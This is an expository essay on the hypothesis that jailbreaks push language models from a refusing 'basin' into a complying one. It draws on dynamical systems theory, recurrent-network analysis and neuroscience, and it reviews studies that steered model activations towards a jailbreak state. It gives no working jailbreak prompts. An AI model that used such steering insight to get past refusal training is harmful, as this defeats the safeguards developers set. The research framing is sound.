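# Jailbreaks as shifts between attractor basins in language model reasoning

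## What is claimed when a jailbreak is called a push into another basin?

A jailbreak is an input that leads a safety-trained language model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. One hypothesis about how jailbreaks work comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change over time according to rules. It holds that a model's processing has more than one self-sustaining regime, much as a landscape can have more than one valley. On this view, a harmful request normally leaves the model in a valley where it refuses, but a jailbreak pushes it over a ridge into a neighbouring valley where it complies. The model then stays there without further pushing.

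Some people who call a jailbreak a push into another basin mean little more than that certain prompts reliably make a model misbehave, while others are making a claim that an experiment could refute. To tell these uses apart, readers need some background on how language models generate text and what mathematicians mean by a basin.

### How a language model answers or refuses

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer computes an adjustment to each vector and adds it on. The running total at each token position is the residual stream, and the numbers that the model computes along the way are its activations. Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, write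 the work of one layer as

$$H^{(l+1)} = H^{(l)} + A^{(l)}(H^{(l)}) + M^{(l)}(H^{(l)}),$$

where $H^{(l)}$ holds the vectors for the whole text at layer $l$. The term $A$ is self-attention, which mixes information between token positions, and $M$ is a small network that treats each position separately. Pythia-410M, the small open model in their experiments, has 24 such layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers.

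After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The software around the model usually samples a token (picks one at random according to those probabilities), appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A page of output takes hundreds of these rounds. Each round changes the text, and therefore the activations, but not the weights, which are the numbers that training sets.

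Many models write some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. They generate it one token at a time, as they do the answer, and each step builds on the text before it. An early turn towards refusing or complying can therefore persist through the rest of the reasoning and into the answer.

A model that has only learned to predict text has no particular tendency to decline a harmful request. Developers then train it further, on examples of good refusals and on ratings of its answers, until a refusal becomes the likely continuation of such a request. This training changes the model's weights, and so the probabilities of its responses, but doesn't add a separate check to the program. A company may also put filters around the model.

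Jailbreaks change those probabilities. Chia and Pan (2025), in *Probing Latent Subspaces in LLM for AI Security*, mention jailbreaks that use misleading instructions, unconventional spelling or strings that look like nonsense. In each case, the model's answer changes even though its weights and the harmful request stay the same.

### One equation with two basins

*Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2022), a neuroscience review, defines a dynamical system as a set of variables and the rules by which they change. The system's state is the values of those variables at one instant. An attractor is a minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. Its basin consists of all the starting states that end up there.

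A system with a single variable is enough to show all of this. Let $x$ change according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x - x^3 + h,$$

where the left side is the speed of $x$ and $h$ is a constant input from outside. Set $h$ to 0. The speed is then zero at $x = -1$, $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, so a system that sits exactly at any of these points stays put. What matters is what happens close by. At $x = -0.9$ the speed is about $-0.17$, which carries the system back down to $-1$. At $x = -1.1$ it is about $+0.23$, which carries it back up to $-1$. So $-1$ is an attractor, and by symmetry so is $+1$. Near 0 the motion runs the other way: from $0.1$ the system moves off to the right, and from $-0.1$ to the left. Zero is the basin boundary.

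The left attractor represents refusing and the right one complying. From $-1$, a push must exceed 1 to have a lasting effect. A push of 0.9 moves the system to $-0.1$, from which it returns to refusing, while a push of 1.1 moves it to $0.1$, from which it continues to complying and stays there after the push ends.

With $h$ held at 0.3, the left attractor moves to about $-0.79$ and the boundary moves towards it, to about $-0.34$, so a push of 0.45 is enough to cross. Returning takes a larger push than before, because the right attractor has moved further right.

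| Input $h$ | Left attractor | Boundary | Right attractor | Push needed, left to right | Push needed, right to left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | −0.21 | 1.09 | 0.67 | 1.30 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 1.13 | 0.45 | 1.46 |
| above 0.385 | none | none | above 1.15 | none | no push suffices |

The left attractor and the boundary meet and disappear when the input $h$ reaches $2/(3\sqrt{3})$, or about 0.385. (UC San Diego's physics lecture notes *Bifurcations* derive this value for a slightly more general version of the equation.) Above that value, the left basin no longer exists, and every starting state ends up at the attractor on the right.

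Suppose someone slowly raises $h$ from 0 to 0.4 and then lowers it back to 0. As $h$ rises, the system stays in the left valley until that valley disappears, then slides into the right one. The left valley reappears as $h$ falls, but the system stays in the right valley and finishes at $+1$, even though the input is the same as when it started at $-1$. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. To bring the system back using the input alone, someone would have to lower $h$ below $-0.385$.

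Real systems also receive random jolts, and here the height of the ridge matters as well as its distance. The equation describes a ball that rolls downhill on a surface of height $-\tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}x^4 - hx$. At $h = 0$ the ridge stands 0.25 above the floor of the left valley; at $h = 0.3$ it stands only about 0.025 above it. An input that roughly halves the distance to the boundary has cut the climb by a factor of ten, and jolts that would almost never have carried the ball across may now do so often. (The ball also rolls back more slowly as the valley gets shallower, which is the basis of proposals to detect a switch in advance.)

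A metastable regime is a basin that holds the system for a long time, until noise pushes it out. *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior* (Mazzucato, 2022) describes metastable attractors in brain circuits that typically last for hundreds of milliseconds before noise triggers a switch to another. Sampling adds a little noise to a language model at every token, so metastable regimes are probably the most we should expect in generated text.

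### Moving the ball or changing the ground

In that example, the system can move to another basin in two ways. A state push changes $x$ and leaves the rules of motion alone. A landscape change, such as raising $h$, alters the rules and with them the position, size and number of the basins. Beisner, Haydon and Cuddington (2003), in *Alternative stable states in ecology*, found both ideas among ecologists. One group thought of a community of species as a ball that a disturbance knocks from valley to valley, while another thought of a changing environment that reshapes the valleys under the ball.

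Removing the cause and watching what happens does not reliably distinguish the two. A push of 1.1 leaves the system at $+1$ after it ends, and so does a temporary rise of $h$ to 0.4, because of hysteresis. Staying switched after the cause is gone is good evidence that two basins exist under the original conditions, and Beisner and colleagues treat it as the experimental test for this, whichever of the two routes the system took.

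If the sign of the first term is changed, so that the rule reads $-x - x^3 + h$, the system has only one valley for any value of $h$. An input of $-2$ holds it at $-1$, and changing the input to $+2$ moves it to $+1$, which takes it from refusing to complying, as far as in the first example. When the input is removed, the system returns to 0 from either side. A jailbreak that worked this way would be just as effective while it lasted, but it would be wrong to call it a push into another basin.

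A prompt arguably resembles both the initial $x$ and $h$. It resembles the initial $x$ because the model reads it before writing anything, so it fixes the state from which the answer starts. It resembles $h$ because it stays in the context, the text that the model can draw on, and self-attention can reach back to it at every later token. A successful jailbreak might put the model on the far side of an existing boundary, tilt the landscape for as long as it remains in the context, or do some of each.

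The words that the model writes also stay in the context, which further complicates the distinction between state and landscape. Beisner and colleagues argue that whether a quantity counts as a variable or a parameter depends on how one models the system. They suggest a rule of thumb that variables respond quickly to the rest of the system, while parameters respond slowly or not at all. In their example, fishing pressure is a parameter if boats take the same catch however many fish there are, but a variable if the fleet responds quickly to the state of the stock. By this rule, the growing answer belongs to the state, and the user's prompt belongs to the landscape because it does not change while the model answers it. That division no longer holds in a long conversation, because a user who reads each reply and adjusts the next message is responding to the model as the fleet responds to the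 stock.

So the claim that a jailbreak is a state push is incomplete until someone has said what the state is and what stays fixed.

### Where the idea came from

Neuroscientists first used attractors largely to explain memory. In the networks that John Hopfield described in 1982, each stored memory is an attractor, and a network that starts from a damaged version of a memory settles into the complete one. This depends on feedback, in which active cells excite one another strongly enough to sustain a pattern after its cause has gone. A more familiar example comes from perception. The Necker cube is a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations while the drawing itself stays the same. Khona and Fiete take such illusions to suggest a system with two attractors, though they add that nobody has traced the effect to a particular circuit.

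Writers on AI safety forums applied the idea to language models. Because a model's output feeds back into its next input, they wondered whether unsafe text makes further unsafe text more likely. To see why this would matter, suppose a plan has 100 harmful steps and a model would carry out any one of them only 1% of the time. If its responses are independent, the chance that it completes the plan is 1 in $10^{200}$. If carrying out the first step instead puts it into a mode in which it carries out all the others, the chance is 1 in 100. Some writers also made the bolder conjecture that unsafe behaviour is an attractor into which a long enough interaction will eventually fall.

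Chia and Pan then stated the hypothesis for jailbreaks, drawing explicitly on the neuroscience. They proposed that a model's internal representations settle into semi-stable configurations after it receives a prompt. Some of these are "safe" states and others are "jailbreak" states, and a disturbance that overcomes the barrier between them can move the model from one to the other.

### Three strengths of the hypothesis

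In the weakest version of the claim, "basin" is a metaphor for a large region of prompts that produce misbehaviour. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) uses the word in roughly this way. Each cell on its map stands for a group of similar prompts, and an "attraction basin" is a connected region where a score for misbehaviour exceeds 0.5. By that definition, 370 of the 394 cells with data for Llama-3-8B lie in a basin, and none of those for GPT-5-Mini do. Such a map may be very useful for finding weak spots, but it doesn't represent movement, so it can't show anything returning to a basin. This version of the claim requires only that bad prompts form extended regions rather than isolated points.

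A more demanding version of the claim is that the model's internal states fall into measurable clusters, with the activations that precede refusals in one region and those that precede compliance in another. To support it, a researcher has to separate the two groups on prompts that weren't used to find the clusters, and more accurately than the prompts' wording alone would allow. Chia and Pan have some evidence of this kind, though it is far from showing two cleanly separated regions. Their classifier sorted prompts into successful and failed jailbreaks with 69.4% accuracy from the activations of one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 56.4% from a separate numerical summary of the prompts' text.

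Activity can form clean clusters without attractors. Khona and Fiete make this point about brains. If a circuit's inputs are simple, or reach it through a narrow channel, its activity will look orderly even if the circuit does nothing to keep it orderly. The same holds for language models, because two kinds of prompt differ as text, and any system that processes them will probably register the difference somewhere.

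The strongest version of the claim is true attraction, and evidence for it has to come from disturbing the system. A refusing state should recover from a small disturbance, but a larger one should push it across a boundary into another state that persists after the disturbance ends, under the same lasting input as before. Neuroscientists have done such experiments in mice. Khona and Fiete describe one in which mice had to remember for about a second which of two responses to make, and researchers interfered with a premotor area during the delay. Either the circuit corrected the error, or its activity jumped to the opposite state and the mouse made the wrong choice. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* reports that briefly inhibiting neurons in the hypothalamus of female mice moved activity out of its usual set of states, after which it returned to the nearest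 point in that set.

There are few comparable results for jailbreaks. Chia and Pan disturbed their model by moving activations from the safe cluster towards the jailbreak cluster. They selected 99 prompts for which the answer had switched in both of two trial runs. When they repeated the test, the change was statistically significant for nine. With a 5% threshold, chance alone could produce up to about five. They also found that the disturbance remained visible in later layers, and suggested that the model might have moved into a stable altered state. The persistence does not show this, because each layer adds to the residual stream, and anything added stays there unless a later layer removes it, whether or not there is an attractor.

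Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They report separate basins for refusal and compliance in Llama 3 8B Instruct, where a basin is a region in which the model's layers squeeze nearby activations together relative to their surroundings. In their demonstration, they moved the activations at only the first token of an answer to a harmless question into the refusal basin. The model refused, and its later tokens fell in the refusal basin too. The switch outlasted the intervention, but it went in the opposite direction to a jailbreak, and it may have persisted partly because the model had already begun writing a refusal.

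Persistence also requires more than a changed answer. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) distinguishes raw switching from persistent escape in setups that repeatedly feed a model's output back to it. A model that starts to comply but refuses two sentences later has switched but not escaped.

The strict definition has a more basic problem. An attractor is where a system ends up when the same rule is applied repeatedly, but a transformer has a limited number of layers and each applies a different rule. Nishikawa and colleagues use "basin" for a set of states that lead to the same output, and explicitly say they don't mean a basin of attraction in the classical sense. *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (2026) looked for resting points in the layer-by-layer motion of four small models and classed only 9 of 111 candidates as attractors. Another 91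 were saddles, which draw states in along some directions and push them away along others.

The basin picture may fit better where a model goes over the same material repeatedly. Diffusion language models, for example, start with masked text and fill it in over many passes. *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes jailbreaks against them as ways round an energy barrier that safety training creates between safe and harmful basins, but says this account applies only partly to other kinds of model. Recurrent networks are the clearest case, since they apply the same rule at every step. Researchers can set the input to zero and search directly for states that the rule leaves almost unchanged. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues did this with networks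 trained to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones.

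## How are attractors found in recurrent neural circuits?

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. If $h(t)$ is the state and $x$ the current input, then

$$h(t+1) = F(h(t), x),$$

with the same $F$ at every step. Once training has fixed $F$, anyone with a copy of the network can work out where it would go from any starting state. But the state may contain a thousand numbers, so nobody can simply draw the landscape and look for valleys. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, described a search that works anyway.

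### Searching for states that stand still

The simplest attractor is a fixed point, a state that $F$ leaves unchanged. Fixed points can be found by running the network without input until its state stops changing, but this misses saddles, because a state near a saddle usually drifts away eventually. Saddles matter for studying basins because the boundary between two basins often runs through one.

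Sussillo and Barak therefore gave every state a score for how fast the network moves there, and minimised the score. For a network that moves in discrete steps, the score with no input is the squared distance between a state and its successor:

$$q(h) = \lVert h - F(h, 0) \rVert^2.$$

The quantity $q$ is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. An optimisation program starts from some state and adjusts that state's values to reduce $q$. The network would not normally follow this path. The program can move towards a fixed point even where the network's own motion leads away from it, which is why it can find saddles.

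The researchers choose starting points by running the network on its ordinary task and recording the states it visits. This keeps the search in the region that matters for behaviour, though it may miss some fixed points.

They then work out how the network behaves around each point they have found. Close to a fixed point, a small deviation $d$ approximately follows the linear rule

$$d(t+1) = J\,d(t).$$

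The matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, describes how much each number in the next state changes when each number in the present state changes. Along certain directions, $J$ multiplies the deviation by a constant called an eigenvalue. The deviation decays if the eigenvalue is below 1 in size, stays about the same size if it is close to 1, and grows if it is above 1. Eigenvalues can be complex numbers, in which case the deviation also rotates. A point where every eigenvalue is below 1 in size is an attractor, and a point with some above and some below is a saddle.

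A network with only two numbers in its state shows the whole procedure. The rule below takes a two-dimensional example from Sussillo and Barak and moves it forward in steps of half a time unit:

$$h_1' = h_1 + 0.5\,(1 - h_1^2)\,h_2, \qquad h_2' = 0.25\,h_1 + 0.5\,h_2.$$

From $(0.2, 0.1)$, one step leads to $(0.248, 0.1)$, so $q$ is $0.048^2$, or about 0.0023. If the network keeps running, it ends up at $(1, 0.5)$ and stays there. Minimising $q$ from the same start leads instead to $(0, 0)$, which is also a fixed point. Repeating the minimisation from enough starting states finds three fixed points in total.

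| Fixed point | Eigenvalues | Small deviations |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.5 and 0.5 | die away in every direction |
| (−1, −0.5) | 0.5 and 0.5 | die away in every direction |
| (0, 0) | 1.18 and 0.32 | grow along one direction, die away along another |

The first two points are attractors, and the third is a saddle on the boundary between their basins. Near the saddle, the boundary runs along the direction in which deviations from the saddle shrink, which is roughly the line $h_2 = -1.37\,h_1$. From $(0.1, -0.1)$, just above this line, the network goes to $(1, 0.5)$, and from $(0.1, -0.2)$, just below it, the network goes to $(-1, -0.5)$.

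Eigenvalues describe what eventually happens to a deviation, which can grow before it shrinks. For example, the matrix with rows $(0.5, 10)$ and $(0, 0.5)$ has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, yet it turns a deviation of $(0, 1)$ into $(10, 0.5)$ after one step, about ten times the original size. A large response to a small push therefore doesn't prove that the push has moved the system into a different basin of attraction.

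### Eight memories and the saddles between them

Sussillo and Barak tried the method on a network of 1,000 units that they had trained to remember three bits. Each of three input channels was usually silent but occasionally delivered a brief pulse of $+1$ or $-1$. The network had to keep outputting the sign of the latest pulse on each channel, which required eight different memories.

The search for fixed points started from 600 states that the network had passed through while switching between memories, and it found 26. Eight were attractors, one for each memory, and 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. The other two had four unstable directions each and no obvious function.

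They then took the switch from one memory to its neighbour and raised the strength of the pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps. As the pulse got stronger, the network passed closer to a saddle before falling back to the first memory. Beyond a certain strength, it went past the saddle and settled into the new memory, where it stayed after the pulse ended. For this network, at least, the picture behind the jailbreak hypothesis is literally correct. The attractors and the saddles between them arose from ordinary training, without anyone designing them.

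Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2019), in *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*, used a two-bit version of the task to measure how large a push is needed to move the network from one attractor to another. They represented the network as a graph, with attractors as nodes and possible switches as arrows, and computed excitability thresholds for the switches. They used the thresholds to judge how easily noise would make the network jump to a wrong memory.

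The network also occasionally used extra dimensions to switch. Researchers often summarise activity by its principal components, the few directions along which it varies most. A direction that matters only during a rare switch contributes little to the total variation, so the summary can leave out the movement involved in switching.

Some trained networks have no exact fixed points where one would expect them. Sussillo and Barak trained a network to report the average of its last two input pulses, and found a two-dimensional sheet of states where its activity changed very slowly. For a task that lasts seconds, a state that takes many minutes to drift works as well as a fixed point. Noise may also make the two impossible to tell apart, so researchers usually accept any state where $q$ falls below some small threshold.

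### Evidence stored along a line

Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied this method to four types of recurrent network trained to judge whether reviews from Yelp and two other collections were favourable or unfavourable. The roughly 500 approximate fixed points they found for each type of network lay along a curve, rather than forming two separate attractors, one for each judgement.

This is a line attractor, a row of resting states so close together that the network can stop almost anywhere along it. At each point, deviations away from the line die out quickly, while deviations along it last. To say how long, the researchers converted each eigenvalue $\lambda$ into a number of tokens,

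$$\tau = \left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right|,$$

after which a deviation has shrunk to about 37% of its original size. An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives a memory of 1.4 tokens, and one of 0.99 gives about 100. In the network they studied most closely, the slowest direction had a memory of about 1,000 tokens and the next two about 100. Yelp reviews averaged 175 words, so very little besides the position along the line could survive from the start of a review to its end.

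Each word moves the state along this line. To calculate how far, the researchers took the word's immediate effect on the state and kept only the part that the slowest direction retains. Favourable words such as "amazing" pushed the state one way, unfavourable words such as "horrible" pushed it the other, and neutral words hardly moved it. By the end of the review, the state's position showed roughly how many more favourable than unfavourable words the network had processed, and the network used this position to classify the review.

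The linear description predicted the next state with an error of about 10%, and these errors accumulated over many steps, so the predicted path diverged from the real one. The network must also do more than count words, since it scored 95.1% on the Yelp reviews, against 93.4% for a simple model that ignores word order. On film reviews from IMDB, however, the simple model did slightly better.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, traced most of the missing accuracy to words like "not" and "extremely". These words push the state off the line attractor in directions that change how the network responds to the next word. The state then relaxes back over five to ten steps. The two largest principal components did not contain these excursions, and the researchers found them only by measuring how each word changed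 the network's sensitivity to later ones.

Unlike a pair of basins, a line attractor has no ridge to cross, and nothing brings the state back after a push along the line, so even a small push has a lasting effect. If a language model kept a running estimate of how acceptable a request was and refused below some cut-off, each sentence of a jailbreak prompt could raise that estimate a little until the model stopped refusing. The change might persist and look sudden from outside, even though the state had moved along a single attractor rather than between two basins.

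Researchers have since run related searches in transformers, and the one mentioned earlier found mostly saddles. In neuroscience, researchers now often train a recurrent network to reproduce recorded brain activity and then analyse the network in place of the brain. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* is a recent example. Like the matrix with a temporary tenfold response, its models of mouse frontal cortex first amplify activity strongly. They then reliably settle onto one of two attractors that correspond to the animal's choices.

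### Describing motion with a few simple rules

When $F$ is unknown, or too complicated to be informative, a researcher can fit a simpler system to the recorded path. A switching linear dynamical system assumes that the state follows one of $K$ linear rules at any moment and sometimes changes from one rule to another. In the general form that Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, give,

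$$h_t = A^{(z_t)} h_{t-1} + V^{(z_t)} u_t + b^{(z_t)} + \text{noise}.$$

Here $u_t$ is the input and $z_t$ is a label from 1 to $K$ that selects the current rule. Each rule has its own matrices $A$ and $V$, constant $b$ and amount of noise. In the basic model, a table gives the probability of each next label given the current one. For example, if rule 1 applies now, there might be a 99% chance that it applies at the next step and a 1% chance that rule 2 does. The fitting procedure estimates the rules, the probabilities and the most likely sequence of labels from the data.

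Suppose rule 1 sends $h$ to $0.5h - 0.5$ and rule 2 sends it to $0.5h + 0.5$, with no noise. The state settles at $-1$ under rule 1 and at $+1$ under rule 2. If there is a 1% chance of switching rules at each step, each rule lasts 100 steps on average. The record of states looks very much like the path of a ball that sits in one valley, then hops to another and sits there.

Pushing the state of this system doesn't make it switch regimes. If someone moves the state from $-1$ to $+1$ while rule 1 applies, it goes to 0, then to $-0.5$ and $-0.75$, and so back toward $-1$. The regime changes only when the label does, and the label doesn't depend on the state. Both regimes are persistent, but each has only one attractor. In a variant called the recurrent switching model, the chance of switching does depend on the state. If rule 2 becomes much more likely whenever $h$ is above 0, then a push past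 0 can have a lasting effect, and the model has something like a basin boundary.

A good fit by the basic model is therefore evidence that behaviour comes in stretches, but it is weaker evidence about basins than it may appear. The number of regimes also partly reflects the researcher's choice of $K$, which is usually made by comparing several values. Both points apply to the switching models that have been fitted to language model reasoning.

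Smith and colleagues connected this approach with the fixed-point search. The search produces a collection of fixed points but doesn't show which one best describes the motion from a given state, and following the linear rules for many steps builds up large errors. To address this, they trained a recurrent network together with a second system that switches between linear rules by itself. At each step, an auxiliary network takes the current state and outputs a candidate for a nearby fixed point, and the second system computes its next state using the main network's Jacobian at that point. Training penalises candidates that aren't fixed points and penalises the second system for diverging from the main network's path.

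On a three-bit memory task like the earlier one, the combined system learned eight fixed points. The linear half could then run through whole trials with much less error than the standard method made when predicting a single step. It has no fixed number of rules, so nobody has to choose $K$. But the method shapes the network during training to make it easy to describe, so explaining an existing network would require retraining it, which might produce a different network.

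### Silencing a circuit and watching it recover

Nobody can write down $F$ for a brain, so researchers have to disturb the circuit itself. They can do this with optogenetics, genetically altering chosen neurons so that light can excite or silence them for a fraction of a second.

The mouse experiment mentioned earlier (Inagaki et al., 2019) worked this way. A cue indicated whether the mouse should lick left or right for a reward, but the mouse had to wait for a second signal before responding. During the wait, neurons in the anterior lateral motor cortex, a frontal region, fired in patterns that predicted the coming lick. The researchers briefly silenced these neurons with light and recorded their activity afterwards.

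Several mechanisms could explain this memory. Individual neurons might be slow to respond, in which case the circuit would need no attractor. However, the Simons Foundation's *How the Brain Holds On to Working Memory* (2019) reports that recordings from inside single cells showed no slowing of their internal dynamics during the delay. The circuit as a whole might instead hold the memory with a continuous attractor, where activity stays at whatever level it has reached, like a ball on flat ground, or with two discrete attractors, like a ball that settles in one of two valleys.

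A brief disturbance can tell these last two possibilities apart. If the ground is flat, activity should stay roughly where the disturbance leaves it, so trials should end at many different levels. If there are two valleys, activity should end at one of two levels, whatever happened in between. To test this, the researchers compared disturbed trials with undisturbed ones, measuring the whole population's activity along the direction that distinguishes the two choices.

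Activity usually recovered but occasionally jumped to the end point for the opposite choice, as expected with two valleys. The animal's licking provided a check on this interpretation that didn't depend on the neural recordings. When activity reached the other end point, the animal licked as though it had received the other cue.

A second experiment, by Finkelstein and colleagues in 2021, disturbed the circuit through its normal inputs. Janelia (2021), the research institute behind the work, reports that mice learned to lick left or right depending on whether the researchers had stimulated their sensory cortex. On some trials, the researchers stimulated it again during the delay as a distraction. This signal reached the motor cortex whenever it came, but it was more likely to change the mouse's choice if it came early. It also had less effect on trials when the motor cortex already showed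 a strong, consistent pattern for the original choice.

In an artificial network built to mimic these recordings, a distraction had to push the network's activity over a barrier to change the choice, and the barrier grew during the delay. A distraction that succeeds early in the delay can therefore fail later, even if it is just as strong. Anyone testing for basins in a language model also has to consider timing, because a disturbance that fails late in an answer might have worked at the first token.

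### How much a recovery proves

Recovery after a disturbance is weaker evidence for attractors within a circuit than it first seems, because outside input may have helped the circuit recover. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a recent review, interprets the silencing results in terms of a discrete attractor driven by input from elsewhere in the brain. On that reading, this input helps shape the basins, and the frontal circuit might not have them on its own.

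After a disturbance, one brain region can restore the signal in another. *Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing* reports that, in mice timing their licks, inhibiting certain cells in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, made frontal activity pause and slip back slightly along its normal path. When the inhibition ended, activity resumed from that earlier point, and the mice licked later. After direct silencing of the frontal cortex, by contrast, the timing signal recovered much faster. The simplest explanation is that the striatum helps to keep track of time and the frontal cortex follows it. Silencing only the frontal cortex might therefore have led researchers to conclude that it maintains the timing signal itself, when it largely receives that signal from elsewhere.

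Khona and Fiete propose a test for locating the memory. If a brain region generates the attractor, or feeds the region that does, a push from one attractor state to another should persist after the disturbance ends. If the region only receives a copy, new input will soon overwrite the change. By this test, the occasional trials on which a mouse's choice flipped are more informative than the many on which activity recovered.

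They also set out more general criteria for attractor dynamics. Activity should stay near a small set of states with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons, and return quickly to that set after a disturbance. The set should also remain the same over time and across conditions, even when the input that normally selects a state is absent. For circuits that add up a signal, such as speed, a further criterion is that equal changes in the external quantity should move the state by equal distances.

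For Khona and Fiete, the defining test is whether a circuit keeps the same set of states across conditions. A circuit whose activity is orderly only because its input is orderly can meet the first two criteria, since disturbances to it also fade, but it will have trouble passing this test once the input is removed. The cells that represent a rodent's head direction pass convincingly, because their activity forms the same ring of states when the animal is awake and when it is in dream sleep with its head direction unchanging. The evidence from the frontal cortex is only partial. The circuit's two end points are similar when the cue comes through different senses, but they appear in a task that the mice have practised for a long time.

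### What these methods require

All of this work depends on knowing the full state, meaning every number that, together with the input, determines what happens next. If a researcher leaves some of these numbers out, two situations that look identical can develop differently, and the difference will look like noise or a boundary that doesn't exist. Neuroscientists accept some of this error when they describe a circuit by its firing rates alone. An artificial network's full state is available in principle, if researchers identify it correctly.

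The system must also apply the same update rule at every step. The score $q$ compares a state with its successor, so a state with $q = 0$ is guaranteed to stay fixed only if later steps use the same $F$. Converting eigenvalues to memory relies on the same assumption. An eigenvalue of 0.99 implies a memory of 100 tokens if the network multiplies by it at every token, but it implies very little if the Jacobian changes at the next step.

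While looking for resting states, or fixed points, the researcher must keep the input constant, or at least stop it from favouring one outcome, but it needn't be zero. Sussillo and Barak trained one network to produce waves at 51 different frequencies, with a constant input to select the frequency. They had to keep that input in the search because the fixed points did not exist without it. The choice of constant input is less obvious for text, since each word is a different input. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used a vector of zeros and checked that the average word in their networks was almost the same as the zero vector, so giving the network no input was close to feeding it an average word repeatedly.

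Finally, the researcher must be able to disturb the state and then leave the system alone long enough to see where it goes. In the mouse experiments, a brief flash of light during the delay disturbed the activity, which then had enough time before the lick either to return or to settle at the other end point.

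## What is the moving state in a language model?

A language model's state can be followed over at least three kinds of steps: from one layer to the next, from one token of its answer to the next, and from one conversation turn to the next. The methods that found attractors in recurrent networks require a complete state, a rule that stays the same from step to step, an input that the researcher can hold constant, and enough time after a disturbance to see where the system settles. Each of the three kinds of steps falls short of these requirements in a different way. Looped models, a less common design that runs the same layers repeatedly before choosing each token, come much closer to meeting them.

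### Layers

Leaving attention to other token positions out of the notation, the residual stream at one position changes by

$$x(l+1) = x(l) + f_l(x(l)).$$

The subscript on $f$ means that each layer has its own rule. If layer 10 adds nothing to some state, that state is a fixed point of layer 10, but layer 11 may still move it a long way. Llama 3.1 8B also has only 32 layers, so a state has few steps in which to settle.

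Researchers can still measure whether the layers bring nearby states closer together or push them apart. Over 32 layers, shrinking the gap between two states by 5% per layer would leave about 19% of it, while widening it by 5% per layer would make it nearly five times as wide. Layer-wise measurements of basins, like the one by Finlayson and colleagues, rely on contraction, where the gap shrinks. Contraction is a weaker condition than attraction because two states can approach each other without approaching any particular point, as two boats in a narrowing river get closer together while both drift downstream.

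Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, go further and propose that the layers act as contractions towards an attractor for each concept. They gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts about four fictional worlds, including Narnia and Star Wars, and found that the activations at layer 24 formed a cluster for each world, although the prompts shared almost no keywords. To show the contraction, they replaced the layers with one map (multiply by a matrix, then add a constant vector) and applied it repeatedly. They chose the matrix, the vector and the number of repetitions that best reproduced the activations at layer 24.

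The fitting procedure only allows matrices that contract, so the contraction is an assumption, not a finding. Chytas and Singh also fitted a separate map for each concept. Each map has a single attractor that every starting state reaches, so it can't contain a boundary between concepts. The clusters do look real and useful. By comparing activations with a cluster's average, Chytas and Singh could detect more than 90% of questions about authors whom a model was supposed to have forgotten. This is evidence that activations form measurable regions, but it doesn't show that activations return to those regions.

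### Generated tokens

The update rule stays the same because the model applies the same weights at every token. The complete state is the text so far, including the prompt, because anyone with the model can recompute the activations from it. But each step adds a token, so the state never repeats and there are no fixed points.

As a model generates text, only a summary of that text can stay constant. A researcher might record whether the latest sentence refuses, or how far the activations lie along some direction, and find that this value stays the same for hundreds of tokens. But the summary is not a complete state, because it doesn't determine what the model writes next. For example, two answers may both be refusing at token 20 when one is about to end and the other is about to continue with "however".

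Real models can only use a limited amount of text, called the context window. If the oldest token drops out whenever a new one arrives, the state stops growing and can recur. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) uses this to treat a language model as a Markov chain, a system in which the present state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. With a vocabulary of $T$ tokens and a window of $K$ tokens, the chain has on the order of $T^K$ states. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and a window of 1,000, that is about $10^{4699}$ states, which is finite but far too many to search.

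Ordinary sampling gives every token a probability above zero. Because the number of possible contexts is finite, there is a smallest such probability, $p$, across all tokens and contexts. Starting from any full window, the model writes any given sequence of $K$ tokens with probability at least $p^K$, so every state can reach every other. A basin in the strict sense would be a set of texts that the model never leaves, and the only such set is the set of all texts. The chain also has a single long-run distribution, which doesn't depend on where it started. Refusing and complying can therefore be metastable regimes at most.

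The argument gives no useful estimate of how long the refusing and complying regimes last. Suppose, as a simplification, that a refusing answer turns to complying with probability $a$ at each token, and a complying one turns back with probability $b$. After $n$ tokens, the influence of the starting regime has shrunk to $(1-a-b)^n$ of its original size. If $a = 0.001$ and $b = 0.0005$, an answer that began by refusing has a 35% chance of complying after 500 tokens, compared with 82% for one that began by complying. After 5,000 tokens, both chances are 67%. A study of only short answers would correctly find that the regime depends strongly on the start, but this would not hold for long answers.

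The theorem is also an odd fit for jailbreaks, because getting from one text to another can take up to $K$ steps, and by then the original prompt has dropped out of the window. In ordinary use, the answer ends long before that, while the prompt is still in the window.

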